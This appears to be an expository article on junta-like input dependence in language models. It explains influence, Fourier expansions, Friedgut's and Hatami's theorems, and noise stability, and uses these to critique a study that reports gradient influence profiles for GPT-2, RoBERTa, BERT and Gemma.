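# Junta-like input dependence in pretrained language models: how few tokens drive the output

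## Language models as functions of their tokens, and what a junta is

A junta, in the mathematics of Boolean functions, is a function of many variables whose value depends on only a few of them. The name comes from voting. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, treats a function of n bits as a rule for an election between two candidates, where each bit is one vote and the output is the winner. The rule is a dictatorship if a single voter decides every election, and a junta if a small fixed committee does.

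A language model is also a function of many variables. Its input is a text split into tokens, and its output is a set of numbers, usually a probability for each token that might come next or fill a gap. As with a voting rule, we can ask how many of the inputs determine the result. If five tokens out of 256 did, a person could check the basis of an answer by looking at those five.

### From text to output

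A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may be split into three or four. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). The rest of the computation is arithmetic on lists of numbers.

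GPT-2 and the other models in question are transformers. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, set out the arithmetic in a form that suits the mathematics below. At each position i the model starts from the embedding of the token there, plus a second list of numbers that encodes the position itself. It then updates these lists layer by layer. The central step in a layer is attention. For each pair of positions i and j the model computes a score $a_{ij}$, which is high when what stands at j is relevant to i, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

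$$\hat a_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_s e^{a_{is}}}$$

The new list at position i is roughly the old one plus an average of the lists at all positions j, weighted by these weights. A small network then processes each position separately, so attention is the only step that carries information between positions. An exponential is never zero, so every token that position i can attend to gets some weight, however small. A trained transformer will therefore hardly ever ignore a token completely, and anyone looking for juntas in one has to look for approximate ones.

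GPT-2 predicts the next token at each position, and a mask in the attention step sets the weight of all later positions to zero. The prediction after token 10 therefore cannot depend on token 11, and only the prediction after the last token can depend on the whole input. Gemma, a more recent family of models from Google, works the same way. RoBERTa, a retrained version of Google's BERT that Facebook released in 2019, has no such mask, so any output can depend on any token. Its training hides about 15 percent of the tokens, and the model learns to predict them from the tokens on both sides.

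Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured how strongly each of 256 input tokens affects the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. They found that only five to ten tokens each held at least a tenth of the total influence, while every other token had a little influence. They called this kind of dependence "junta-like".

### Which output, which change, which average

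"A few tokens drive the output" is not yet a claim that anyone could test. It leaves three things open.

A model like GPT-2 returns 50,257 probabilities at every position, and a researcher can study the whole list, the probability of the correct token, or only which token is most likely. The choice affects which input tokens matter. Changing "The capital of France is" to "The lovely capital of France is" will shift many of the probabilities a little but almost certainly leave "Paris" as the most likely token. Averaging the outputs over all positions also gives earlier tokens more influence, because in GPT-2 the first token of a 256-token input can affect all 256 predictions, while the last can affect only one.

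A token can also change in more ways than a bit, which can only flip. We can replace the token with any of 50,256 others or with a blank, delete it, or keep it and shift its embedding slightly. These are different experiments. For example, replacing "France" with "Spain" changes the answer to another capital, replacing it with a comma leaves no question to answer, and deleting it also moves everything after it one position to the left.

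Finally, influence is an average over inputs, so it depends on which inputs are used. These could be ordinary text or random strings of tokens, which resemble nothing in the model's training data. A token position that hardly matters in one collection may be decisive in the other.

Boolean functions are a good starting point because all three choices have standard answers. The output is one bit, the only possible change to an input bit is a flip, and the average weights all $2^n$ inputs equally. Hahn and Rofin give a transformer a vocabulary of two tokens, +1 and −1, so everything below applies to it directly.

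### Juntas and influence

Let f be a function that takes n bits, each +1 or −1, and returns +1 or −1. *On the Relationship between Energy Complexity and other Boolean Function Measures* (2018) defines f as depending on variable i if flipping bit i changes the output for at least one input. This is a very weak condition, because even with 256 bits, one input out of $2^{256}$ is enough to meet it.

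A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k variables, which are the same variables for every input. An approximate junta agrees with some k-junta on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. The approximate definition is the useful one here because a function can still meet it when other variables affect the output on only one input in a billion.

Influence puts a number on each variable. O'Donnell calls voter i pivotal if flipping that one vote changes the winner. The influence of variable i is the share of inputs on which it is pivotal:

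$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \Pr_x\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right]$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is x with bit i flipped. For functions with real-valued outputs, such as probabilities, one takes the average of $\left((f(x) - f(x^{\oplus i}))/2\right)^2$ instead. On outputs of ±1 the two agree, because half the difference is then always 0 or ±1. The total influence is the sum over all variables. Another name for it is average sensitivity, and the reason is easy to see: it is the average number of bits whose flip would change the output.

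If a function g ignores bit i, it gives the same answer on any two inputs that differ only in that bit. Whenever f gives different answers on such a pair, g must be wrong on one of the two. Hence g disagrees with f on at least $\mathrm{Inf}_i(f)/2$ of all inputs. A junta that errs on at most 10 percent of inputs must therefore include every variable whose influence exceeds 0.2, though those variables alone are often not enough.

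### The Fourier expansion

Every function of ±1 bits is also a polynomial in them, in exactly one way, and no variable in it needs a square, since $x_i^2 = 1$. O'Donnell's example is the majority of three votes:

$$\mathrm{Maj}_3(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1 x_2 x_3$$

This is the Fourier expansion. Each product of variables represents a set of variables, and the number in front of it is that set's Fourier coefficient. The degree of the function is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient, which is 3 here. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) lists the degree as 0 for a constant function, 1 for a dictator, and k for a k-junta (strictly, at most k).

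For a function with outputs ±1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so each can be read as a share. The influence of a variable is the sum of the shares of all groups that contain it. In the majority of three, $x_1$ belongs to two groups with a share of ¼ each, so its influence is ½. This agrees with the fact that its value decides the output exactly when the other two variables disagree, which happens for half of the inputs. Summing the influences of all variables counts each group's share once per member, so the total influence is the average degree weighted by the shares. In the example, this is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, which equals the sum of three influences of ½.

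O'Donnell (2021) uses the expansion to prove that the total influence is never smaller than the variance of the output, a result called the Poincaré inequality. A function that returns +1 and −1 equally often has variance 1, so its total influence is at least 1.

### Friedgut's theorem, and how little it gives at 256 variables

No influence exceeds 1, so a k-junta has total influence at most k. Ehud Friedgut proved a kind of converse in 1998. If f has total influence I, then for every ε some junta on at most $2^{O(I/\varepsilon)}$ variables agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The bound does not depend on n. *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models* (Bouyrie, 2017) extends the result to real-valued inputs, which is why language model researchers have taken an interest in it.

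This is a striking mathematical result, but it places no real limit on how many of 256 tokens a function can depend on, at least at the error rates one would care about. With ε = 0.1 and the constant hidden in the O set to one for illustration, a function that returns +1 and −1 equally often has I ≥ 1, so the theorem allows at least $2^{10} = 1024$ variables, more than the 256 available. *Towards a Proof of the Fourier--Entropy Conjecture?* (2019) notes that, in general, theorems of this type become trivial once the total influence reaches the order of log n, and that very little is known beyond that point.

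The theorem also needs outputs of ±1. Hahn and Rofin use the mean of all the bits as one of their examples, and a rescaled version of it shows what goes wrong with real-valued outputs. Let

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{16}(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{256})$$

The sum of 256 independent, uniform ±1 bits, divided by 16, has variance 1 and total influence 1. This is the lowest total influence that the Poincaré inequality permits for that variance, and a dictator, which depends on a single bit, has the same value. But the scaled sum depends equally on all 256 bits, and a function of only k of them can account for at most k/256 of its variance. It also has degree 1, so low degree does not imply few variables either. A language model's probabilities are real numbers, so low total influence alone is no evidence of a junta.

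### Four test functions

We will test the measurement methods on four functions of bits. The first three are standard and behave as expected.

*A single bit.* The output is $x_1$. That bit has influence 1 and all others have influence 0.

*Parity of 8 bits out of 256.* The output is the product of eight particular bits. Flipping any of the eight always changes it, so there are eight influences of 1 and 248 influences of 0, and the total is 8. The Fourier expansion has one term, of degree 8. This is an 8-junta, and as clean a one as could be. (The parity of all 256 bits would have 256 influences of 1.)

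*Majority of 255 bits.* A bit is pivotal only if the other 254 split evenly, which happens with probability $\binom{254}{127}/2^{254}$, or about 0.05. The sum over all 255 bits is about 12.75, more than for the parity, though no single bit matters much.

The address function has 264 inputs, 8 address bits and 256 data bits. The address bits encode a number from 0 to 255, and the output is the data bit with that number. A prompt that lists 256 people with their telephone numbers and ends with a question about one person's number has the same structure. The name in the question is the address, and the listed numbers are the data.

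A data bit is pivotal only when the address points to it, which happens on one input in 256, so its influence is 1/256. Flipping an address bit moves the pointer to another data bit, which differs from the old one half the time, so each address bit has influence ½. The total influence is 8 × ½ + 256 × 1/256 = 5.

The expansion gives the same number. *One-way communication complexity and non-adaptive decision trees* (2021) writes the function as a sum with one term per address, in which a product of address bits selects the right data bit. Multiplying this out shows that every group with a non-zero coefficient consists of one data bit and a subset of the address bits, as *Fourier entropy of threshold functions and their compositions* (2026) also notes. There are 256 × 256 such groups, all with the same share. The average group has five members, one data bit and four address bits, and the largest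 has nine.

### Turning influences into a count

Saying that "few" variables matter requires a count, and there are several ways to compute one from a list of influences.

One way to measure how many variables matter is to count those that each hold at least a tenth of the total influence. Another is the participation ratio, the square of the sum of the influences divided by the sum of their squares, which equals m when m variables have equal influence and the rest have none. A third is the smallest number of variables that together hold 90 percent of the total influence. A fourth, which does not use influence, is the size of the smallest junta that disagrees with the function on at most 10 percent of inputs. The last row of the table describes a single input rather than an average over inputs. It gives the smallest number of that input's bits that determine the output whatever the other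 bits are.

| | Single bit | Parity of 8 | Majority of 255 | Address function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables it depends on | 1 | 8 | 255 | 264 |
| Total influence | 1 | 8 | 12.75 | 5 |
| Variables with at least a tenth of the total | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 8 | 255 | 12.5 |
| Variables for 90% of the total | 1 | 8 | 230 | 136 |
| Smallest junta with at most 10% error | 1 | 8 | about 230 | 213 |
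| Bits that settle one input | 1 | 8 | 128 | 9 |

All the counts agree for the single bit and the parity. They nearly agree for the majority, except that the tenth-of-the-total rule gives zero important variables. That result is reasonable in the sense that no variable stands out, but it is strange for a function that depends on 255 of them.

The three counts differ for the address function, which has a total influence of 5. Eight variables each have at least a tenth of that total, because each of the eight address bits has influence ½ and each data bit has only 1/256. The participation ratio is 25 divided by just over 2, or about 12.5. Reaching 90% of the total, or 4.5, takes 136 variables, because the address bits contribute 4 and it takes 128 data bits to contribute the remaining ½.

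The smallest junta is larger still. It must include all eight address bits, because leaving one out causes an error of at least ¼ by the pairing argument above. When the address points to a data bit outside the junta, the junta's output is wrong half of the time. To keep the error at 10 percent or less, the junta can omit at most 51 of the 256 data bits. It must include the other 205, which brings its size to 213 of the 264 variables.

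For this function, 213 is a more trustworthy count of the relevant variables than 8. Someone who knows only the eight "important" bits can predict the output no better than by tossing a coin, because the output comes from the data bits, even though those hold only a fifth of the influence.

The tenth-of-the-total rule, which Haris and colleagues used to arrive at five to ten tokens, calls for further caution because it guarantees a small count. In any function, at most ten variables can each have a tenth of the total influence, and at most nine can if the remaining variables have any influence. A count of five is still informative, because those five tokens hold at least half of the total, whereas five tokens in a flat distribution over 256 would hold about 2 percent. This shows that influence is concentrated, but it is not evidence that the other 251 tokens could be removed.

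### Fixed sets and sets that move with the input

The last row of the table shows a third property of the address function, which is that nine bits determine the output on any one input. These are the eight address bits and the one data bit they point to. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) uses a function of this type and describes the obvious way to compute it, which is to look up the address bits and then the relevant data bit. Nine look-ups are always enough, but no fixed set of nine bits, or even 200, is enough for every input.

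"The output depends on few tokens" can thus mean two things. Under fixed-set dependence, the same few positions determine the output on every input, as in a junta. This would be strange in a language model, because certain positions would matter whatever words were there (though some positions, called attention sinks, do draw attention in this way). Under per-input dependence, a few tokens determine the output on each input, but which tokens matter varies between inputs. This is closer to what one would expect of a reader, since the relevant line in the telephone list could be anywhere.

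Averages over inputs distinguish the two poorly. Each data bit of the address function has influence 1/256, and so does each bit of the rescaled mean $\frac{1}{16}(x_1 + \dots + x_{256})$ from above. But every bit of the mean shifts the output slightly on every input, while a data bit of the address function has no effect on 255 of every 256 inputs and determines the output on the rest.

The choice of inputs can also turn one kind of dependence into the other. If every prompt in a collection is a request for the same person's telephone number, the address never changes, and the function equals a single input bit on that collection. It would be correct to call the function a dictator on those prompts, but wrong to assume that the result holds for others.

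### Pseudo-juntas

Hatami (2010), in *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences*, defines a k-pseudo-junta, a kind of function whose relevant variables can change from input to input. The definition is roughly as follows. Each set of variables S has a test that depends only on the values of the variables in S and either passes or fails. For a given input, the revealed variables are those that belong to at least one set whose test passes. The function is a k-pseudo-junta if knowing which variables are revealed, and their values, always determines the output, and if the average number of revealed variables over all inputs is at most k.

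An ordinary k-junta qualifies as a pseudo-junta if the test for its k variables always passes and all other tests always fail. The address function qualifies with k = 9. The test for the set of address bits always passes. Each data bit also has a test, on that bit and the address bits together, that passes when the address points to that bit. *Sensitivity Lower Bounds via Locally Testable Codes* (Yoshida and Zhang, 2026), by two of the three researchers behind the "junta-like" finding, describes pseudo-juntas as juntas whose relevant coordinates may vary with the input in a structured way.

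Hatami proved that a k-pseudo-junta has total influence at most 2k and, conversely, that every function with small total influence is close to a pseudo-junta. (For fair bits, his influences are half the size of those above, because he redraws a bit at random where O'Donnell flips it, and the redrawn bit is unchanged half the time.) Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, calls his own theorem much weaker than this one. The strength of Hatami's theorem is the range of cases it covers, not its numerical bounds. At an error of 10 percent, his general bound on k is at least $e^{10^{18}}$, which is far too large to show how many tokens out of 256 a model needs.

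Low total influence does not imply closeness to a junta when the bits are not fair coins, as an example of Hatami's shows. Take 256 bits, each of which is 1 with probability 1/256, and let the output be 1 if any bit is 1. A filter that looks for one rare word anywhere in a passage works like this. The total influence is at most 2. But any small fixed set of positions will nearly always contain only zeros, and the output is then still 1 about 63 percent of the time, so a junta on those positions errs on about 37 percent of inputs. Words in real text are much more like these rare bits than like fair coins. *Approximation of biased Boolean functions of small total influence by DNF's* (2017) explains that fair bits don't help either if the output is rarely 1, as with "the next token is *Paris*".

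The rare-word filter is still a pseudo-junta, with k = 1. Suppose the rule is to reveal exactly the bits that are 1. It reveals one bit on average, and the output is 1 if any bit is revealed and 0 otherwise. But inferring a 0 when no bits are revealed requires knowing the rule. Someone who saw only the revealed bits, without knowing the rule, would have to check all 256 positions to be sure that the word is absent. So a function can be a pseudo-junta with a very small k and still have inputs on which no small set of tokens determines the output by itself.

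## Gradient influence in GPT-2, RoBERTa, BERT and Gemma

A token's embedding is a list of numbers that can change by any amount, whereas a bit can only flip. We can therefore use a derivative to measure how fast a model's output changes as one token's embedding changes. Geometric influence is the average size of that derivative over many inputs. Haris and colleagues used it to get their count of five to ten tokens.

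The name comes from Keller, Mossel and Sen (2009), in *Geometric influences*, who defined the measure for yes-or-no functions of real numbers. Such a function divides space into a region where the answer is yes and a region where it is no. The influence of a coordinate is, roughly, the average amount of boundary that one meets when moving along that coordinate. For a smooth function f the definition becomes

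$$I^{\mathcal G}_i(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right|$$

For a language model the computation has four steps.

1. Run the model on a text and pick one number from its output, such as the probability of the correct next token. This number is f.
2. Compute the derivative of f with respect to every number in every token's embedding. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the model, does this in a single backward pass. For 256 tokens in the smallest GPT-2, it returns 256 lists of 768 derivatives.
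3. Reduce each token's list to one number, usually its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares).
4. Repeat on many texts and average the results for each position. The outcome is the model's influence profile.

The order of the last two steps matters. For the function $x_1x_2$ with random signs as inputs, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average is 0, but its average absolute value is 1.

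The main advantage of gradients is that they need little compute. One forward and one backward pass cover all 256 tokens of a text, while trying every possible replacement of every token would take 256 × 50,256 runs of GPT-2, or almost 13 million.

### One variable or all of them

Geometric influence uses absolute values, while the Boolean influence of a real-valued function uses squares. With squares, the single variable $x_1$ and the scaled sum $\frac{1}{16}(x_1 + \dots + x_{256})$ both have a total influence of 1. With absolute values, $x_1$ still has a total of 1, but the scaled sum has a total of 16 because each of its 256 derivatives is 1/16.

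If a sum of k equally weighted variables has variance 1, each weight is $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the total geometric influence is $\sqrt{k}$. Comparing totals across functions requires equal variances, because doubling a function doubles its total.

The total can be pictured as how much the output can rise when every input shifts by up to a small amount r, each in whichever direction raises the output. The single variable rises by r and the scaled sum by 16r. Keller and colleagues proved the corresponding fact for yes-or-no functions in which raising an input never turns a yes into a no. For these functions, the sum of the influences is the rate at which the yes region grows when every input may shift a little.

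They also proved that the total depends on the choice of axes. With Gaussian inputs, randomly rotating a convex region raises the total, on average, to at least the order of $\sqrt{n}$, provided the region meets a mild regularity condition and its probability is not close to 0 or 1. The two functions above are an example, because the scaled sum is $x_1$ rotated onto the diagonal. This dependence on the axes is useful when the axes are tokens, because we want to count tokens.

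The 768 axes of a token's embedding are not meaningful units to count, so a measure of the token's influence should not depend on the choice of axes. If we sum the absolute derivatives along them, rotating the axes can change the sum by a factor of up to $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28. Rotation does not change the gradient's Euclidean length. Haris and colleagues do not state which of the two measures they used.

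### Junta theorems for smooth functions

Friedgut (1998), in *Boolean Functions With Low Average Sensitivity Depend On Few Coordinates*, proved the junta theorem: a Boolean function with total influence I can be approximated to within error ε by a function of $2^{O(I/\varepsilon)}$ variables. The exponential is unavoidable in general, because Friedgut also constructed functions that need a junta of about this size. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) recounts this construction and proves a far better bound for weighted votes, which need only I² times a polynomial in 1/ε variables.

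*Edge-isoperimetric inequalities and influences* works out the constant. Leaving aside a correction term, the bound is

$$I \cdot e^{I/(2\varepsilon)}$$

where ε is now the mean squared error for outputs of 0 and 1. A junta that averages f over the omitted variables, and then rounds to 0 or 1, is wrong on at most twice that share of inputs. To guarantee at most 10 percent wrong answers we therefore set ε = 0.05. With I = 1 as before, the bound is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 variables.

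*Optimal Bounds on Approximation of Submodular and XOS Functions by Juntas* (2013) points out that the theorem fails for real-valued outputs if only the total of the squared influences is small, as the scaled sum illustrates, and proves that it holds if the total of the absolute influences is also small. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) proves a version for monotone real-valued functions of bits, with a similar limit on the absolute influences.

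For continuous inputs there are two analogues. Keller, Mossel and Sen's applies to Gaussian inputs and to yes-or-no functions in which raising an input never turns a yes into a no. If

$$s = \sum_i I^{\mathcal G}_i\sqrt{-\log I^{\mathcal G}_i}$$

then some function of at most $e^{cs/\varepsilon}$ coordinates, for a constant c, gives the same answer on all but a fraction ε of inputs. Bouyrie removed the restriction to yes-or-no functions in *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models*. His bound on the number of coordinates, for Gaussian inputs, is

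$$\exp\left(O\left(\frac{I}{\varepsilon^2}\left|\log\frac{\varepsilon^2}{I\,\lVert f\rVert_2}\right|\right)\right)$$

where ε is the average absolute error and $\lVert f\rVert_2$ is the root mean square of the output.

The proof works by averaging f over every coordinate whose influence is at most a threshold η. The result is a junta on the remaining coordinates. There are at most I/η of these, because each contributes at least η to the total influence I. Most of the proof is spent showing that the averaging changes f very little. This requires an extremely small η, which is why the bound is so large.

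With I = 1, $\lVert f\rVert_2$ = 1, ε = 0.1 and the hidden constant set to one, the exponent is 100 × log 100, and the bound is $10^{200}$ coordinates. This is the theorem that covers the quantity Haris and colleagues measured, but its bound is vacuous for an input of 256 tokens.

Neither analogue applies to text, because both assume that the coordinates are independent, while the words of a sentence depend on each other. Keller and colleagues call dependent inputs the most challenging direction for extending their results, and remark that the natural definition of influence is unclear in that case. The theorems also assume that inputs vary smoothly, whereas an embedding in GPT-2's table takes only 50,257 values. So the theory gives a good reason to prefer absolute derivatives to squares, but it does not justify conclusions about juntas from a gradient profile measured on text.

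### The measurements

Haris and colleagues gave the models 256-token inputs and used PyTorch to collect the gradients with respect to the input embeddings. Their main comparison covers GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, and an appendix adds BERT. They call the Gemma model Gemma-2B in the main text and Gemma-2-2B in the appendix, which are the names of two different releases.

The inputs came from two distributions. One was uniform, which presumably means that every token in the vocabulary was equally likely at every position. The other was "the distribution the model learns". The paper doesn't define this phrase, which could mean ordinary text or text that the model itself generates. It also doesn't give separate counts for the two distributions.

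They report that influence is concentrated on a few tokens and that all the others have little. They also find that the first and last tokens are consistently the most influential, which they say partly agrees with earlier observations of attention sinks.

They argue from this concentration that Friedgut's theorem is too loose to explain how transformers behave. They read the theorem as predicting at most 1,024 variables with a tenth or more of the total influence, whereas the plots show five to ten. They conclude that average sensitivity, the quantity in the theorem, does not capture how simple the models are, and they propose noise stability as a better measure.

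The appendix also breaks the influence down by layer and by attention head (one of several copies of the attention step that a layer runs in parallel). Some layers of the deeper models had hardly any influence on the output. In Gemma a middle layer stood out, and in RoBERTa and GPT-2 a few layers had more influence than the rest. The plots for two heads in each of the four models all show the same concentration, with the first and last positions again the most influential.

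These breakdowns are harder to interpret than the main result. After the first layer, attention has mixed information from other positions into the vector at position 40. A large derivative there means that position 40 matters to the rest of the computation, but not necessarily that token 40 does. Layers are also hard to compare because a derivative measures change per unit. If the vectors in one layer are ten times as large as in another, a one-unit shift is a much smaller relative change.

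### Details that would change the meaning

Haris and colleagues publish the profiles as plots, without a table of values, and leave out several details of the set-up.

The most important detail is which number the experiments differentiated. The theoretical model averages the final vectors over all positions before computing scores. If the experiments did the same with GPT-2, earlier tokens would have an advantage.

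We can work out how much this would matter by itself. Suppose that the list at each position depended equally on all tokens up to that point. The first token would then hold a share of

$$\frac{1}{256}\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{256}\right) \approx 2.4\%$$

of the total, and the last token about 0.0015 percent. So averaging would not lift any token to a tenth of the total, and it would make the last token the least influential of all. The reported peaks must have another source. If they differentiated only the final prediction, a peak at the last token would be much less surprising, because GPT-2 computes that prediction from the list at the last position.

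Haris and colleagues also do not state whether their 256 tokens include special tokens. The standard software for BERT and RoBERTa puts a start marker before the text and an end marker after it, and Gemma's adds a start marker. If these are counted, some of the most influential tokens are not words. A marker that is identical in every input has no influence in the Boolean sense. Its derivative can still be as large as any other token's, but it would describe the response to a change that never happens.

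They also don't report how many sequences they averaged over. If five tokens decided a model's output on each text, at positions that varied randomly from text to text, a profile from a single text would have five tall peaks. Averaged over thousands of texts, every position would have about 1/256 of the total, and none would come near a tenth. The same model would therefore look junta-like or flat depending on how many texts were averaged.

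The published profiles show fixed-set dependence if they are averages over many texts, and the consistent peaks at the two ends point towards that. If the profiles come from only a few texts, the peaks away from the ends may mark important words in those texts.

### What a count of five to ten implies

The comparison with 1,024 is invalid because that figure, Friedgut's bound for I/ε = 10, limits the size of a junta that approximates the function, not the number of variables with a tenth of the influence. The count also could not have exceeded 1,024, since there were only 256 tokens.

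The rule counts tokens that each have at least a tenth of the total influence, so it can never count more than nine when every token has some influence. The upper end of "five to ten" is therefore not evidence about transformers. The lower end is solid evidence that the gradients are very uneven, because five such tokens hold at least half of the total influence, and each has at least 25 times the share it would have if influence were spread equally. The figure to quote is that half of the total, rather than the ratio to 1,024.

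But a count of this kind leaves the rest of the profile almost completely open. Here are three profiles that fit it.

| | Five tokens with 18% each | Nine tokens with 10% each | Five tokens with 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all other tokens together | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Tokens with at least a tenth | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Participation ratio | 6.2 | 11.1 | 19.6 |
| Tokens for 90% of the total | 5 | 9 | 206 |

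(In each case, the remainder is split equally among the other tokens.) Readers who know only that five tokens pass the threshold cannot tell whether 90 percent of the influence comes from 5 tokens or from 206. Publishing the sorted list of influences would show which is true.

Even a complete list would not establish that a model is close to a junta, as the address function with its eight dominant inputs showed. Using derivatives instead of flips does not solve this problem. A Fourier polynomial contains no squares, so it is linear in each variable, and its derivative at an input of ±1s is exactly half the difference made by flipping that variable. The address bits therefore still have influence ½, and the data bits still have influence 1/256.

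### Small shifts and whole words

A transformer's output is not linear in each token's embedding, so its derivatives can differ greatly from the effect of replacing a word. Haris and colleagues define influence both by flipping an input and by taking a derivative, but their influence profiles use only derivatives.

The two are related by a formula from calculus. If e is the embedding of the present token and e′ that of its replacement, then

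$$f(e') - f(e) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(e + t(e'-e)\big)\cdot(e'-e)\,dt$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the list of derivatives with respect to the embedding. Finding the effect of the replacement requires adding up the derivatives along the whole path from the old embedding to the new one, but the gradient gives them only at the start. The model was also not trained on the points in between, because no word has an embedding halfway between those of "France" and "Spain".

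Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 99.9 percent after "The capital of France is". When one answer competes with the rest, the model computes its probability p from a score z as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of this function is p(1 − p), which is only 0.001 here because p is so close to 1. If the score falls steadily by 14 in total as "France" turns into "Spain", the gradient at "France" gives an estimated drop in probability of 14 × 0.001, or 1.4 percentage points, but the probability actually drops from 99.9 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

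It can also overestimate the drop. If the model's starting probability is 50 percent, the slope is 0.25, and the same fall in the score gives a predicted drop of 350 percentage points, compared with a true drop of 50.

The word has the same effect on the score in both cases, but the undecided case contributes 250 times as much to the average gradient of the probability. A profile based on probabilities will therefore mostly describe the texts on which the model is unsure. One based on scores would weight the two cases equally, which is another reason why it matters which output Haris and colleagues differentiated.

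Attention can hide a word's influence from the gradient in the same way, because its weights also come from a softmax. When one position already receives nearly all the attention, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights, even though a different word could redirect the attention entirely.

The address function is a good test because attention can compute it with an error below 0.001 on every input. Each of the 256 data positions gets a score of 5 for every address bit that matches the corresponding bit of its binary index and −5 for every bit that does not. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the data bits. The table compares the two ways of measuring influence on this example.

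| | Flipping the bit | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Each address bit | 0.5 | 0.00045 |
| Each data bit | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Share of the eight address bits | 80% | 0.4% |

Flipping bits gives the same concentrated profile as before, with the eight address bits far above the rest. With derivatives, the profile is almost uniform over the 256 data bits, the address bits nearly disappear, and no input has as much as a tenth of the total. In the telephone list, the gradient would be large for the number the model is about to copy and small for the name in the question.

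Real models are less extreme because their attention is often spread over many positions. But the example shows that gradient-based and replacement-based influence can differ by more than a few percent, enough to change which tokens appear to matter.

The length of the gradient can also mislead because it measures how sharply the output changes in the steepest direction in the embedding space, whereas replacing a token moves the embedding in one particular direction. In 768 dimensions, a shift in a random direction changes the output on average about 3 percent as much as an equally long shift in the steepest one. Differences between word embeddings are not random directions, so the true figure could be well above 3 percent or below it. It may also vary between positions, which would change the ranking of the tokens as well as the sizes of their estimated influence.

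The obvious check is to compute both profiles on the same texts and compare the token rankings. The second profile would come from replacing each token in turn with a few dozen others drawn from real text. With 50 replacements per token, this takes 12,800 runs per text, which is feasible for a model as small as GPT-2. If the same five to ten tokens ranked highest in both profiles, the gradient result would be much better supported.

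## Adding noise to every token at once

Influence measures what happens when one token changes and all the others stay the same, so it can miss a dependence completely. If a text gives a date twice, replacing either mention leaves the other in place, so both mentions look unimportant even if the answer depends only on the date. Haris and colleagues propose noise stability, which compares the model's output on a text with its output on a copy in which any number of tokens may have changed.

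They prefer it for different reasons, arguing that average sensitivity is defined for functions of bits, does not extend naturally to real-valued inputs, and would be impractical to estimate there by sampling. But geometric influence is a natural extension to real-valued inputs, and they use it for their own profiles. One can also estimate average sensitivity by sampling, replacing one random token in each of many texts and multiplying the average change by 256. This requires many texts, because most single replacements change the output little, but only two runs of the model per text.

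Their objection that Friedgut's theorem is too loose would be a reason to use a new measure only if that measure had a better theorem about juntas. The theorem for noise stability is about Fourier degree instead, and a function of low degree can still depend on every token.

### Noise stability for bits

Take a random input x and make a noisy copy y. Each bit of y equals the corresponding bit of x with probability ρ, and otherwise a fair coin decides it. The coin restores the old value half the time, so at ρ = 0.9 each bit flips with probability 5 percent, which comes to about 13 flips in 256 bits. The noise stability of f is

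$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x)f(y)\right]$$

For outputs of ±1, stability is the share of pairs on which the outputs agree minus the share on which they differ. A stability of 0.9 therefore means the outputs agree on 95 percent of pairs. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) interprets the noise as voting machines that misrecord some votes.

A product of three bits keeps, on average, a factor ρ for each bit in it, or ρ³ altogether. O'Donnell uses this to write the stability in terms of the Fourier coefficients:

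$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) = \sum_S \rho^{|S|}\hat f(S)^2$$

For the majority of three bits, single bits have ¾ of the weight and the group of all three has ¼, so the stability at ρ = 0.9 is ¾ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.9³, or about 0.86.

Total influence uses the same weights but multiplies each by the size of its group instead of by ρ to the power of that size. For very light noise, the stability falls short of its maximum by about (1 − ρ) times the total influence. With heavier noise this approximation fails, because total influence counts the weight of a 200-bit group 200 times, while stability can lose that weight only once. At ρ = 0.9, a group of three loses 27 percent of its weight and a group of 30 loses 96 percent. Choosing ρ therefore sets the group size at which weight starts to count as unstable, which is an advantage over a single number like average sensitivity.

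### Noise stability for Gaussian inputs

Embeddings are lists of real numbers, so Haris and colleagues define noise stability for inputs that follow a normal distribution. The noisy copy is a mixture of the input X and an independent draw Z:

$$Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

At ρ = 0.9 the second factor is about 0.44. The square root keeps the variance of every coordinate at 1, so Y looks like an ordinary input. The stability is again the average of f(X)f(Y).

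Products of variables are no longer enough to write down every function, because the square of a Gaussian variable is not always 1. Hermite polynomials take their place. For one variable the first three are 1, x and $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$, and for several variables one multiplies them together. The formula keeps its shape:

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) = \sum_\alpha \rho^{|\alpha|}\tilde f(\alpha)^2$$

Here α lists the power of each variable, and the degree |α| is the sum of those powers. A function of one bit has degree at most 1, but a function of one Gaussian variable can have any degree. For example, the sign of $x_1$ has Hermite terms of every odd degree.

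### From stability to low degree

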